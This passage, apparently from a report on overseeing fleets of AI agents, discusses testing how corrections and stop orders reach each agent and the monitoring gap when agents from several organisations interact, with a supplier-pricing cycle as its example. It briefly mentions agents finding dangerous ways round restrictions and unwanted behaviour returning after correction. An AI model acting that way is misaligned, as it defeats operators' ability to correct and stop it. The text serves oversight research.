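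Tests on the safe copy should therefore include a correction and an order to stop. The operator can time how long each takes to reach every agent, then check whether the unwanted behaviour returns from a file, a memory or another agent. The operator should also specify which arrangements are acceptable before counting workable alternatives. Otherwise, the count would give a high score to a fleet that finds dangerous ways round a restriction, as well as to one that finds useful ways round a broken tool.

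### Fleets that cross organisations

These measurements require an operator who can see and test the whole fleet. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues described a "population-scale monitoring gap" that arises when agents from several organisations interact. Each organisation may see everything its own agents do but not the pattern those agents form with other organisations' agents.

In one of their examples, many customers use agents to find the cheapest supplier. A small price cut sends all the agents to one company, which raises its price as demand rises. The agents then move together to the next company, where the same thing happens. Each agent is doing its job and each company's log may look normal, so only someone who can see all the switching together would recognise the cycle. This is an example of what Walker and colleagues call panarchy.

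Organisations that agree on common rules can close part of the gap. They can report incidents to one another, test their agents in a shared environment, and keep signed records of their agents' actions that investigators can combine. Whoever runs the platform can look for synchronised behaviour and slow or pause transactions. Nobody has the authority to require any of this on the open internet, and Reid and colleagues report that the infrastructure for monitoring whole populations of agents does not yet exist there.

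Few companies consulted in mid-2026 were deliberately connecting agents, even within their own organisations. But agents can already interact through shared documents, calendars and code, and a company may not know that a customer or supplier is using one. The company can test its fleet against simulated outside agents, but it has to guess how other organisations have built their agents.
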